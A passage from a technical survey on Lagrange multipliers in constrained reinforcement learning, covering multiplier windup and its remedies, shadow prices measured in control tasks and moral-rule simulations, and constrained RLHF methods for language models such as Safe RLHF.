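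This reasoning works well for spending limits. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* points out that an agent with a spending budget can always do nothing, which leaves a known margin equal to the budget. Under more general constraints, doing nothing may only just satisfy the rule. The same is true of a moral prohibition with a budget of zero. A robot that never leaves its depot commits no violations but still has no margin, so the formula gives no cap on the multiplier.

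A cap set safely high also does little to prevent windup. A cap of 20 would not have affected the slow robot, whose λ peaked at 8.75. To set a tighter cap, the developer needs to know roughly what the exchange rate is.

### Holding or draining the total

The next table shows the effect of some remedies on the robot that spends 50 updates on route A and then obeys. The long-run cost is the average cost that training settles at, assuming the robot by then responds quickly to λ.

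| Remedy | λ after 50 updates | Clean updates until λ is back at 6 | Long-run cost (budget 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.75 | 110 | 0.25 |
| Cap of 7 on λ, stored total still growing | 7 | 110 | 0.25 |
| Cap of 7 on λ, stored total held | 7 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Leak of 0.1% per update | 8.54 | about 80 | 0.31 |
| Leak of 1% per update | 6.91 | about 10 | 0.5 |

If the code caps λ but lets the stored total grow, λ recovers no faster than without a cap. The total still reaches 8.75, and λ stays at 7 for 70 clean updates before falling. *Conditional integration* avoids this by holding the total fixed whenever λ is at a limit and the current error would push it past that limit. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026), on controllers for physical machines, uses a softer rule that at each step removes a fraction of the previous step's overshoot. If that fraction were one half, the robot's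 total would never rise more than 0.35 above the cap, and λ would return to 6 after a little over 40 clean updates.

A leaky integral shrinks the total by a fixed percentage at every update, so old violations gradually stop counting. But λ then falls even when the robot is exactly on budget, and only continued violations can raise it again. A larger leak clears the windup faster but leaves the rule permanently under-enforced by a wider margin. With a leak of 0.1%, the robot has to stay 0.06 over budget to keep λ at 6. With a leak of 1%, λ settles at 2.5, and the robot takes route B on every trip, at twice the permitted cost.

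*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the running total altogether. It calculates λ afresh from current cost estimates, with a quadratic penalty on λ that makes the answer unique and lets it change smoothly. In the simplest case of this idea, with penalty strength ρ,

λ = max(0, (cost − d)/ρ)

This is proportional control. It doesn't accumulate past violations, so λ can't wind up, but holding λ at 6 requires a permanent excess of 6ρ. For small problems with a finite table of states, the paper bounds how far the resulting policy can exceed the budget and fall short of the best return.

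Another option is to reset λ when the system starts to comply. Resetting it to zero removes the windup but also discards what the robot had learned about the correct value of λ, so the robot goes back to route A and accumulates another 60 excess violations. Resetting to a value saved from an earlier settled period works better, provided the correct value hasn't changed since then.

### What the 2026 rules prove

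Hou and colleagues combine PID control with conditional integration and a cap of 50. They prove that the stored total can't grow while λ is at a limit and the error would push λ past it. They say this doesn't prove that the multiplier or the policy converges.

The guarantee is narrow because holding the stored total constant doesn't remove the violations already in it. Hou and colleagues' controller adds 0.02 times the stored total to λ at every update. With their settings, if a robot took route A, λ would reach its cap of 50 after 44 updates, with a stored total of about 75. If the robot then obeyed the constraint, λ would stay at 50 for nearly 300 more updates. If the robot had instead spent another 100 updates on route A with no hold in place, λ would stay there for about 1,000. Hou and colleagues therefore also clip the stored total once the error changes sign, so that λ leaves the cap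 sooner.

With the rule switched off, the average cost rate in the worst 5% of episodes rose on all three tasks tested, most clearly on a button-pressing task, from 0.414 to 0.668. Each task had five training runs, and each policy was evaluated on 20 episodes, so the worst 5% is a single episode. The paper makes no claim of statistical significance because the runs varied so much.

The hold most likely helps when λ is at its floor of zero. On the button task, λ was above zero in only 7.6% of updates in the main runs, so the hold would mostly have kept the total from falling far below zero. With their settings and no hold, 1,000 updates without a violation would leave the three-route robot with a total of −250. It could then take route A for about 130 updates before λ rose above zero. With the hold, λ rises at the first violation. Hou and colleagues mention a more direct check, which is to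 compare the traces of λ and the stored total with and without the hold.

Centorrino and colleagues have a stronger theorem for a different rule. They feed the floored multiplier back into the stored total s:

λ = max(0, s + K_P × x), with s′ = K_I × (λ − s)

Here x is the excess cost and s′ is the rate at which s changes. While λ is positive, s grows or shrinks in proportion to the excess, as in ordinary PI control. When λ is zero, s falls towards zero and never goes below it. The process provably can come to rest only where the policy and the multiplier satisfy the standard optimality conditions, including complementary slackness. For convex problems with a strictly feasible solution, it always converges to such points.

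The rule handles the multiplier's floor but not a cap, so a developer who needs a cap must add a separate safeguard. Centorrino and colleagues leave derivative control under such limits as an open problem. Their proof covers continuous change rather than discrete updates, and their examples come from optimisation, game theory and predictive control. A neural network policy's return is not a concave function of its parameters, so the convergence result doesn't apply to a trained policy.

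### Reading a capped multiplier

If λ finishes at its cap, the correct value may be above or below the cap. In the table's third row, λ reaches its cap of 7 when the correct value is 6, because the robot hasn't yet responded to the current penalty. The cap is a lower bound on the correct value only if the policy is the best one for that λ and is still over budget, because the best policy for any λ above the correct value would be within budget.

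A developer can test whether accumulated violations have inflated λ by holding it at the cap and continuing to train until the violation level stops changing. If violations settle below the budget, λ had risen above the value needed to meet it. If they stay above the budget, the developer can train a separate policy only to minimise violations. If that policy also exceeds the budget, no value of λ can satisfy the constraint, and λ at the cap reflects only the limit the developer chose.

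## Prices measured in control tasks and simulated moral dilemmas

The λ logged during training may not match the price of a rule, because it can be inflated by earlier violations, partway through an oscillation or stuck at a cap. The price is the slope of the frontier between return and the constraint budget. A developer can estimate it by averaging λ over the settled part of one run, by training again at a nearby budget and comparing the returns, or by training policies at many fixed values of λ and drawing the frontier through the results.

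### Three estimates and their errors

Averaging the logged λ takes only one run, but the average includes any errors in the log, such as missing scale factors or windup. In Rawat's carbon-budget factory, dual ascent gave 1.40 instead of the exact value of 1.20, perhaps partly because emissions ended below the budget. The price on a concave frontier is higher at stricter budgets, so 1.40 may be closer to the correct price for the emissions the factory reached.

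Retraining at a nearby budget avoids λ altogether. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats a shadow price as a first-order prediction of how the best objective changes when a limit loosens slightly, in units such as dollars per kilowatt. The difficulty is choosing how slightly. Suppose returns vary from run to run with standard deviation s, and the developer trains n times at each of two budgets that are Δ apart. The standard error of the estimated price is then

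(s/Δ) × √(2/n)

If the three-route robot's measured return has a standard deviation of 0.5, estimating its price of 6 from ten runs at a budget of 0.25 and ten at 0.35 gives a standard error of 2.2. Raising the second budget to 0.5 cuts the error to 0.9. Raising it to 1.25 cuts the error to 0.2, but the estimate falls to 2.5 because the frontier bends at 0.5. A developer who doesn't know where the frontier bends can't tell whether a precise estimate is one price or an average of two.

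Training at a range of fixed multipliers shows where the curve bends. If the developer trains the three-route robot at 25 logarithmically spaced values of λ from 0.1 to 10, the lowest 14 produce route A, the next eight produce B and the top three produce C. The lines between these three points have slopes of 4/3 and 6, which are the correct prices. No value in the sweep produces the policy for a budget of 0.25, so the sweep gives the price there but not the behaviour. In real training each point is also noisy, and smoothing the curve can move the bends.

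The sweep takes a lot of compute because each point requires a separate training run. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies teams of agents that share constraints, trains one model and applies different multipliers when the agents choose their actions, so a single training run produces the whole curve. But the model learned its estimates under the multipliers used in training, so points at very different multipliers may fall short of the true frontier.

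### The price of morality in a simulated city

*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) measures how much value a simulated self-driving car loses by following each of several moral theories. Its measure, the *price of morality*, is the largest difference, across all states, between the value of the best policy that ignores an ethical framework and the value of the best policy that obeys it. This is the total loss from imposing the framework, whereas λ is the marginal loss from tightening a constraint slightly. *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020), by the same researchers, introduced the measure with a library robot that had to stay quiet and keep its distance from people. The robot took a longer path to comply, and its price of morality was 12.7 units of value, or 15.2%.

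The car drives in a city with streets, county roads and highways, which have speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour. On each road it meets light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 and heavy traffic with probability 0.2, and chooses to drive ten miles per hour below the limit, at the limit, or ten above it. Its reward depends on the time it takes, so the price of morality is essentially the value of lost driving time.

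The car follows simplified versions of three moral theories. Divine command theory forbids certain states outright. Virtue ethics allows only what appears in example drives by a moral exemplar. The theory of prima facie duties, which the philosopher W. D. Ross set out in 1930, holds that people have several basic duties that can conflict. The car has a duty of smooth operation, which it neglects by driving slowly in light traffic, and a duty of careful operation, which it neglects by speeding or by driving at the limit in heavy traffic. Neglecting either duty carries a penalty, which is larger for careful operation, and the expected total penalty must stay within a tolerance, which is the budget.

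The table gives the price of morality on three journeys, as a percentage of the value of the best unrestricted policy.

| Framework | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding forbidden | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Speeding forbidden, and driving at the limit in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
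| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Cautious example drives | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Cautious example drives that also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The second and sixth rows, for divine command theory and virtue ethics, are identical because both theories give the car the same best policy, and the price depends only on the policy.

The sixth row also fills in a missing tolerance. The cautious drives keep to the speed limit in light traffic and the low speed in heavy traffic, which is exactly the behaviour that neglects neither duty, so their price is the price of a tolerance of zero. Dividing the differences between rows by three gives the marginal price, in percentage points per unit of tolerance:

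| Change in tolerance | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.21 |
| 3 to 6 | 1.37 | 1.57 | 0.98 |
| 6 to 9 | 1.35 | 1.55 | 0.83 |

The marginal price falls as the tolerance grows, as expected on a concave frontier. On tasks 1 and 2 it barely changes between tolerances of 3 and 9, so a single λ would be about right across that range. Task 3 has the highest total price at every tolerance and the lowest marginal price. The duties slow the journey most on task 3, but a little more tolerance would save the most time on task 2.

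These slopes only approximate λ*, because the price of morality is the largest loss in value over all states. Suppose a rule lowers the value of trips from the car's home by 2 and the value of trips from a side street it never enters by 5. The price of morality is 5. If one more unit of tolerance cuts the loss at home to 1 but leaves the side street unchanged, the price of morality stays at 5, while λ* for trips from home is 1. Svegliato and colleagues solve the car's problem as a linear program, and solvers normally return each constraint's multiplier with the solution. They could therefore have reported λ* exactly, but they report only the total price of morality.

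On one illustrated route, a car with a tolerance of 9 uses all of it on the first road, where it sometimes speeds in light traffic and drives at the limit in heavy traffic. It neglects neither duty on the remaining roads. The price is an average over the whole trip, but the people along the first road bear all of the neglect.

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics, none with a background in ethics, to make the car obey a rule, first by stating duties and a tolerance for violating them and separately by editing the reward. The rule banned speeding in heavy traffic and allowed the car to speed in light traffic or drive at the limit in heavy traffic at most once per trip in expectation. Every policy developed with the tolerance was optimal and had exactly one expected violation, while most policies developed by editing the reward broke the rule or were slower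 than necessary. Development took 24 minutes on average with the tolerance and 45 with the reward.

The study had only seven participants, and its task favored the tolerance because fixed penalties rarely hit a requirement like "at most once in expectation." It is still useful evidence that experts struggle to find the right exchange rate by hand. Svegliato and colleagues prefer constraints partly because they regard task and ethics as incommensurable, yet their table yields a rate between the two.

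### Frontiers for eight control tasks

Spoor and colleagues ran the sweep on a much larger scale, with neural networks on eight standard simulated tasks. In four, a small robot navigates while avoiding hazards, and in the other four, a legged robot runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. They trained ten policies at each of 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10 and plotted the average return and cost over the last 5% of training. The sweep and a comparison of ways to set λ together took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor core-hours.

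The slope of the frontier varied within some tasks. On Circle, where the robot earns reward by circling, the frontier was steep up to a cost of about 20 and much flatter beyond. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it was steep below a cost of about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and steep again above 300. On Button, the slope was nearly constant.

Hopper's curve can't be a true frontier, because a true frontier never gets steeper as the budget grows. The sag in the middle must come from imperfect training, noise or the smoothing of the curve. Spoor and colleagues suspect that smoothing causes a related oddity on Hopper and Push, where return rises with λ over a small range.

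They used the smoothed curves to estimate the λ* at which cost should equal each limit. λ* was higher at the tighter limit on all eight tasks, as expected from theory. On Hopper, λ* for a limit of 400 was 0.07, which is below the smallest multiplier in the sweep and so presumably an extrapolation.

The next table compares λ* for the navigation tasks with prices obtained by retraining. Each retraining price is the increase in average return when the limit rose from 10 to 25, divided by 15, under one of the two automatic rules that Spoor and colleagues tested.

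| Task | λ* at limit 10 | λ* at limit 25 | Price from dual ascent runs | Price from PI runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1.07 | 0.80 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| Goal | 4.67 | 2.31 | 1.08 | 0.16 |
| Button | 7.95 | 4.33 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Push | 2.24 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

If λ* were a price in raw units, the retraining price would lie between the two λ* values in its row, but it never does. On Button, λ* is at least 12 times too large. The main reason is that Spoor and colleagues scale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so their λ doesn't measure return per unit of cost.

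The negative retraining price on Circle would mean that a looser rule lowers the return, but its standard error is 0.24, so it is compatible with a small positive price. On Goal, the PI runs overshot both limits, with costs of 27.5 at a limit of 10 and 30.8 at a limit of 25. The price of 0.16 divides the gain in return by 15, the difference between the limits, although the cost rose by only 3.3. Dividing by the actual change in cost gives 0.71, much closer to the 0.98 that the same correction gives for dual ascent. Developers who retrain should divide by the change in the cost their policies reached, not by the change in budget.

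A fixed multiplier could also miss its limit badly. On Circle, the λ* of 0.8 was supposed to produce a cost of 25 but produced 4.75. Its return was 45.2, close to the 46.1 of PI control, which reached a cost of 23.4. Between those two policies, each extra unit of cost adds only about 0.05 to the return, and when the return changes this little, a slight error in λ changes the cost a lot. Over all sixteen combinations of task and limit, the fixed multiplier and PI control each exceeded the limit in seven, while dual ascent exceeded it in four, by less than three units of cost each time.

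No method of setting λ was best throughout. Among results that stayed within the limit, dual ascent was best in seven combinations of task and limit, PI control in six and the fixed multiplier in two. On Goal at a limit of 25, all three exceeded it. The ranking changed between limits on the same task. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of the PI controller, so the comparison may understate how well a tuned one can perform.

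The measured frontier also depends on the learning algorithm. In a preliminary test on Circle, Spoor and colleagues repeated the sweep with SAC, which reuses old experience, in place of PPO, which learns only from fresh experience. The SAC frontier had a different shape, and PPO got the better trade-off. The task and the rule were the same, so the slope depends partly on the algorithm. If an algorithm learns poorly, the measured exchange rate can be too high because it hasn't found ways to comply that sacrifice little reward, or too low because it hasn't found high-reward ways to break the rule.

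### Killing and over-harvesting in a survival game

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, measured prices for rules that look more like moral ones. Their agents play Craftax, a survival game in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and fights off monsters. They wrote three rules, each meant to forbid something that earns points:

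- *No Killing* counts every harmless creature the agent kills, such as a cow. The agent can farm plants for food instead.
- *Sustainability* counts every unit of wood beyond eight in an episode.
- *Proportional Force* counts every hostile creature the agent kills from more than five tiles away, as a sign that it struck first.

An agent with no rules scored 37.1 points on average. It killed a harmless creature in 95% of No Killing episodes and took about five units of wood too many per Sustainability episode. It almost never broke Proportional Force, so the Lagrange multiplier for that rule was about zero.

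Singh and colleagues compared four training methods. The Lagrangian method's strictest budget still allowed half a killing per episode. On No Killing, the other three methods produced agents that almost never killed and scored between 30.9 and 31.9. This compliance therefore lowered the score by five to six points, about 16%. Singh and colleagues also estimated the marginal value of a violation at about 2.5 points for a killing and 1.1 for a unit of excess wood.

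The marginal value on No Killing can be checked against the scores of four of Singh and colleagues' agents. They report violation rates per step, and an episode length of about 305 steps fits their other figures for the second and third agents in the table. Assuming that length for all four agents gives a rough number of killings per episode for each.

| Agent | Score | Killings per episode | Points gained per extra killing, from the row above |
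|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 10 points per killing | 31.8 | 0.01 | |
| Lagrangian, budget 0.5 | 34.3 | 0.5 | about 5 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 point per killing | 35.3 | 0.9 | about 2.3 |
| No rules | 37.1 | 2.2 | about 1.4 |

The reported 2.5 points per killing is close to the average over the whole range, 5.3 points for 2.2 killings, but the estimate for the first half-killing is twice as high. This fits another result, that agents allowed two or four killings per episode scored no better than agents allowed one. A designer who used 2.5 to estimate the loss from tightening a limit of half a killing to a near-total ban would probably guess too low. The estimates are rough because each agent had only three training runs. For example, the Lagrangian agent scored 2.7 points less than the agent without rules, plus or minus 1.7.

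The multipliers from dual ascent matched the theory. On No Killing, λ rose only when the budget was tighter than the unconstrained agent's violation rate, and stayed near zero for looser budgets. Based on the estimate in the table, a budget of four killings is loose and a budget of two barely restricts the agent.

### Violations that bunch together

Mean score and mean killings are both averages over episodes, so training at any λ rates two agents equally if they have the same averages. Suppose one robot frightens one pedestrian every second day, and another frightens five pedestrians every tenth day. Both average 0.5 a day, so if their returns are equal, training doesn't favor either robot, even though on the worst tenth of days the first frightens one person and the second frightens five.

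Singh and colleagues designed one of their four training methods to tell such agents apart. It scores each episode as a whole and tolerates up to k violations. Within that limit, the game score counts almost in full, minus one point per violation. Beyond it, the game score counts for almost nothing. For an agent with 34 points and a tolerance of one, the first killing lowers the episode's score by about 1 point and the second by about 35. Under a Lagrangian, each killing would lower the score by λ.

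Among agents with nearly equal scores on No Killing, the average over the worst tenth of episodes was 1.04 killings for the per-episode method, 1.14 for the Lagrangian agent and 2.20 for the agent with a fixed penalty of one point. The per-episode agent killed more than once in 0.4% of episodes, the Lagrangian agent in 1.3% and the fixed-penalty agent in 13.8%. The per-episode agent's gain over the Lagrangian agent is real but small. The Lagrangian agent also had an average budget of 0.5, and its training did not require it to stay within one killing in each episode.

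The difference was much larger on Sustainability. At about 34.5 points, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations with the per-episode method and 3.73 with the Lagrangian. The Lagrangian agent committed more than one violation in 55% of episodes, compared with 10% for the per-episode agent. This comparison is harder to interpret because one of the training runs collapsed, and because the charge of 1 point was almost as large as the 1.1 points a violation earned, so the per-episode agent gained little from using its tolerance.

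Singh and colleagues gave agents with an ordinary fixed penalty a running count of their violations, to test whether the per-episode method did better only because its agents could see that count. The count hardly changed the fixed-penalty agents' worst episodes, which averaged 1.12 killings with it and 1.18 without it. The per-episode method's protection also seems not to have lowered average reward relative to the Lagrangian method. With a tolerance of one, the per-episode agent lost 2.9 points compared with the agent without rules, and the Lagrangian agent lost 2.7, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

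Singh and colleagues consider a Lagrangian constraint sufficient for a rule that limits power use or bandwidth, because a heavy day and a light day cancel out. But a creature killed in one episode gains nothing from the agent's restraint in the next. A designer who wants a multiplier for a rule that limits killings can redefine the cost, for instance as one for each episode with more than one killing and zero for the rest. The agent then needs to see how many creatures it has killed so far in the episode, and λ becomes the number of points it gives up for each episode with multiple killings that it avoids.

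## Multipliers in language-model training

A program can count killings and points in Craftax, but no program can simply count the harm in a chatbot's answer, so developers have to build both the reward and the cost themselves, usually from human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, a model learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot towards answers that this model scores highly. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to score harm and limited the chatbot's average harm score, which gave the safety rule a Lagrange multiplier. Their chatbot is small and old by now, but much of the later work builds on their formulation, data or released scoring models.

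### Building the two scores

Their crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to financial crime. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. With separate rankings, the crowdworkers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they had to give a single overall preference.

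The reward model r learns from the helpfulness rankings through a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

A reward gap of 1 means about 73% of comparisons favour the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The cost model c uses the same formula to predict which of two answers is more harmful. It also learns from the safety labels to score harmful answers above zero and safe ones below. A cost of 0 means a 50% chance that an annotator would call the answer unsafe, and a cost of −3 means about 5%.

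Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in their first round of training and to −3 in the next two. The average doesn't measure how often an answer's cost exceeds zero. If one answer has a cost of 3 and three others have a cost of −5, the average is −3 and the model meets the limit, although one answer in four is almost certainly harmful. The training signal also rewards a harmless answer for scoring as even more harmless, so lowering its cost from −3 to −6 is worth 3λ units of reward.

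### The multiplier in Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* updates the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − d)

This update rule keeps λ positive without a floor, but it changes λ slowly when λ is small. With α = 0.04, the setting for the later rounds, and an average cost one unit over budget, an update raises λ from 1 to about 1.04, but from 0.1 only to 0.1004. After a long safe period, λ would take many updates to recover.

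Like Li and colleagues' method, *Safe RLHF* penalises the chatbot for moving away from a *reference model*, here the version that existed before this round of training. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and a coefficient β sets its strength. Dai and colleagues divide the reward and cost terms by 1 + λ but arrange the KL penalty so that the division leaves it unchanged, so the penalty grows relative to the reward as λ rises. With their β of 0.1, its strength in reward units is 0.1 when λ is 1 and 0.5 when λ is 9.

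Researchers trained Alpaca-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, for three rounds. From the second round on, they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 points more helpful than Alpaca-7B on the Elo scale used in chess. Both qualities could improve because the starting model was well below the frontier, so these gains don't measure the shadow price.

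Dai and colleagues plot λ, which started at 1, against a moving average of the cost in their training curve for the first round. They use the curve to show that λ falls once the model satisfies the limit.

They also compared the adaptive λ with seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged each trained model's answers against Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 5 or more, and of 0.5 or less, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adaptive method.

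In theory, this advantage should disappear with the right fixed weight. The KL penalty gives each λ a single best model, so training with a fixed weight equal to the correct multiplier has the same ideal result as training with an adaptive one. The seven weights may have missed that value, since they include nothing between 2 and 5. Alternatively, the path of λ may matter because real training stops before it reaches the ideal model. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is correct.

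### The dual with one unknown

The KL penalty also makes the price easier to calculate. The problem is now to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, with the average cost at most d. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the derivation. For any λ, the best model reweights the reference model's answers:

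new probability = reference probability × exp((r − λc)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Putting this model back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of λ alone:

g(λ) = β × average over prompts of ln Z + λd

Here Z is the reference model's average of exp((r − λc)/β). The search over billions of network parameters has become a search for one number. The slope of g is

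g′(λ) = d − average cost of the reweighted model

so at the minimum the model exactly uses up its budget, unless it already meets the budget at λ = 0. The curvature is

g″(λ) = Var(c)/β

where Var(c) is the variance of cost among the reweighted model's answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. A small increase in λ therefore lowers the average cost at a rate of Var(c)/β. Turning this around gives the rate at which the price changes with the budget:

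dλ*/dd = −β/Var(c)

The multiplier changes sharply with the budget when the answers to a prompt are nearly equal in harm, because shifting from one answer to another then barely changes the harm. The change is smooth, so there are no corners like those that gave the three-route robot a whole interval of multipliers.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often. The harmful one has r = 2 and c = 1, the harmless one has r = 0 and c = 0, and β = 1. The average cost is then the share of harmful answers. Reweighting makes the odds of the harmful answer exp(2 − λ), and a budget of d requires odds of d/(1 − d), so

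λ* = 2 + ln((1 − d)/d)

| Budget: share of harmful answers | λ* |
|---|---|
| 0.88 or more | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3.10 |
| 0.1 | 4.20 |
| 0.01 | 6.60 |

At a budget of 0.25 the multiplier is 3.10. Of this, 2 comes from the harmful answer being 2 units more helpful, and 1.10 comes from the KL penalty, because the model must move away from the reference model's even split. At a budget of 0.75 the multiplier is below 2, because lowering the budget moves the model back towards the reference. At 0.25 the multiplier changes at a rate of −1/(0.25 × 0.75), or about −5.3, so raising the budget to 0.26 lowers it by about 0.05.

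If the two answers were equally helpful, following the rule would lose no helpfulness, but λ* at a budget of 0.25 would still be 1.10. So a positive multiplier in a language model doesn't by itself show that safety and helpfulness conflict. When the helpfulness gap is 2, λ* at this budget is 2 + β × ln 3, which approaches the gap only as β approaches zero.

### Setting the price when the model answers

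Chittepu and colleagues use the formula without retraining the model. They collect 2,000 prompts, draw 20 answers to each from a frozen model, score every answer for reward and cost, and search for the λ that minimises g on this sample. When a user asks a question, the system draws 20 answers and returns the one with the highest r − λc. They call λ* "a shadow price for harmfulness", and they calculated it for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at several budgets. The last column in the table gives the rise in λ from the row above divided by the change in budget.

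| Budget for average cost | λ* | Average cost reached | Rise in λ* per unit of tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 | |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 | 0.1 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 | 0.8 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 | 1.4 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 | 4.2 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 | 63 |
| −5.00 | none exists | | |

As the budget tightens, the multiplier rises slowly at first and then steeply. This matches its slope with respect to the budget, −β/Var(c), because Var(c) is close to zero when the system already picks nearly the safest of its 20 answers every time. With 20 samples, the average cost can't fall below that of always picking the safest sampled answer to each prompt, so the budget of −5 is probably impossible because of the sample size as well as the model.

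These multipliers are deliberately high. To allow for differences between the calibration prompts and real use, Chittepu and colleagues resample the calibration set 10,000 times and report the 97.5th percentile of λ*. That probably explains why they report 0.07 at a budget of −3.50, which the system already met with λ = 0. It also helps explain why, for most budgets, the cost is about 0.13 lower than it needs to be.

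They also prove a bound on the error in λ, but it is too loose to support the table. If rewards, costs, β and the largest λ considered all have size 1, the bound becomes informative only with more than nine million answers per prompt, and they used 20. Their test on new prompts is better evidence. In that test, a smaller λ broke the limit and a larger one gave up helpfulness unnecessarily.

λ can be interpreted as an exchange rate only if the system scores complete answers. Some methods instead steer the model word by word. Chittepu and colleagues call λ a principled heuristic in those methods, because the exact adjustment to the next word would require averaging over every possible continuation.

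### Faster ways to train under a limit

Li and colleagues sort the training methods by how thoroughly the model adapts to each λ. *Safe RLHF* takes a few training steps between updates of λ. Multi-shot methods train the model almost to its optimum for each λ, which uses a lot of computing power. One-shot methods use the closed form to find λ first and train the model only once, but a neural network may not reach the ideal model that the formula assumes. Li and colleagues' optimistic updates are meant to stabilise the *Safe RLHF* approach without adding an inner training loop.

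Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reduce the number of models that developers have to train. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It works because the closed form runs backwards, so a model's probabilities reveal the scores for which it is optimal. Du and colleagues solve the formula for cost:

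c = (r − β × ln(new probability / reference probability)) / λ + a constant for each prompt

They first train a model on the helpfulness comparisons alone and use it in place of r. Then they train the final model so that the costs this formula derives from it match the annotators' judgements about which answers are more harmful. This takes two models, whereas *Safe RLHF* needs three. The formula divides by λ, so it breaks down when the rule doesn't bind and the correct λ is zero.

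In the version with a proof, people label sampled answers as safe or unsafe. The algorithm turns the share of unsafe labels into a cost and adjusts λ by dual ascent, up to a cap. The final model is drawn at random from all those produced during training. The cap comes from assuming strict feasibility, meaning that some model keeps the cost strictly below its limit. The paper considers this reasonable because a model that refuses harmful requests is safe, if less helpful. In practice, it treats the cap as a setting to tune.

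Du and colleagues tested two simpler versions. One fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other starts from the model trained at λ = 2 and updates λ using the released *Safe RLHF* cost model, which takes less than an hour of extra training. They compared both versions with six earlier models on two sets of prompts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into common falsehoods, both versions beat all six. On the *Safe RLHF* test prompts, the models with λ fixed between 2 and 4 beat most of the earlier models and roughly matched P-SACPO. The adaptive version did better than P-SACPO but worse than the third-round *Safe RLHF* model. A well-chosen fixed λ can do well, as the closed form suggests, but adapting it afterwards still helped.

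### The case for a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, want to abandon the adaptive multiplier. They argue that it makes training unstable and that its guarantees hold only for an average over training, whereas nobody can sensibly average the parameters of large models. They train instead on

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − d)

with a fixed λ. They prove that if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest reward, the best model exceeds the budget by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best model within budget.

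Unlike an ordinary fixed penalty, this one applies only to cost above the budget. For the three-route robot with a budget of 0.25, any λ above 6 makes the even mixture of routes B and C the best choice. In the two-answer example, any λ of at least 3.10 works. Pandit and colleagues' formula gives a λ of 200 for an ε of 0.01, but they use a moderate value in practice.

The size of the penalty in this method no longer gives the price, because penalties of 7 and 700 have the same ideal result. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. It treats a constrained problem as training against the worst weight in a set, and proves that any bounded set works if it contains an optimal multiplier. With one rule and weights from zero to λ, the worst weight is λ when the model is over budget and zero when it is under, which is the rectified penalty.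 The shadow price then appears only as the average penalty across updates. If the penalty is 12 and the price is 6, training can hold the robot at its budget only if the penalty is active in about half of the updates.

The theoretical case against adaptive multipliers is weaker than Pandit and colleagues suggest. With the KL penalty, the correct λ leads to the correct model without averaging, and Li and colleagues give a guarantee for the last model in training. As Pandit and colleagues acknowledge, the rectified penalty limits only the average cost over prompts, so it protects against a single harmful answer no better than a multiplier does.

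Their second criticism is that the cost model can give a safe answer a positive cost just because annotators compared it with even safer ones. With k answers to a prompt, they count k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, and argue that the comparisons therefore outweigh the labels. Their counterexample uses five answers. But in the formula that Dai and colleagues published, each comparison comes with the labels of both answers, so five answers give ten comparisons and twenty label terms. If all five are safe and the rankings are consistent, the best-fitting cost of the most harmful one is at most zero, because above zero the labels push its score down harder than the comparisons push it up.

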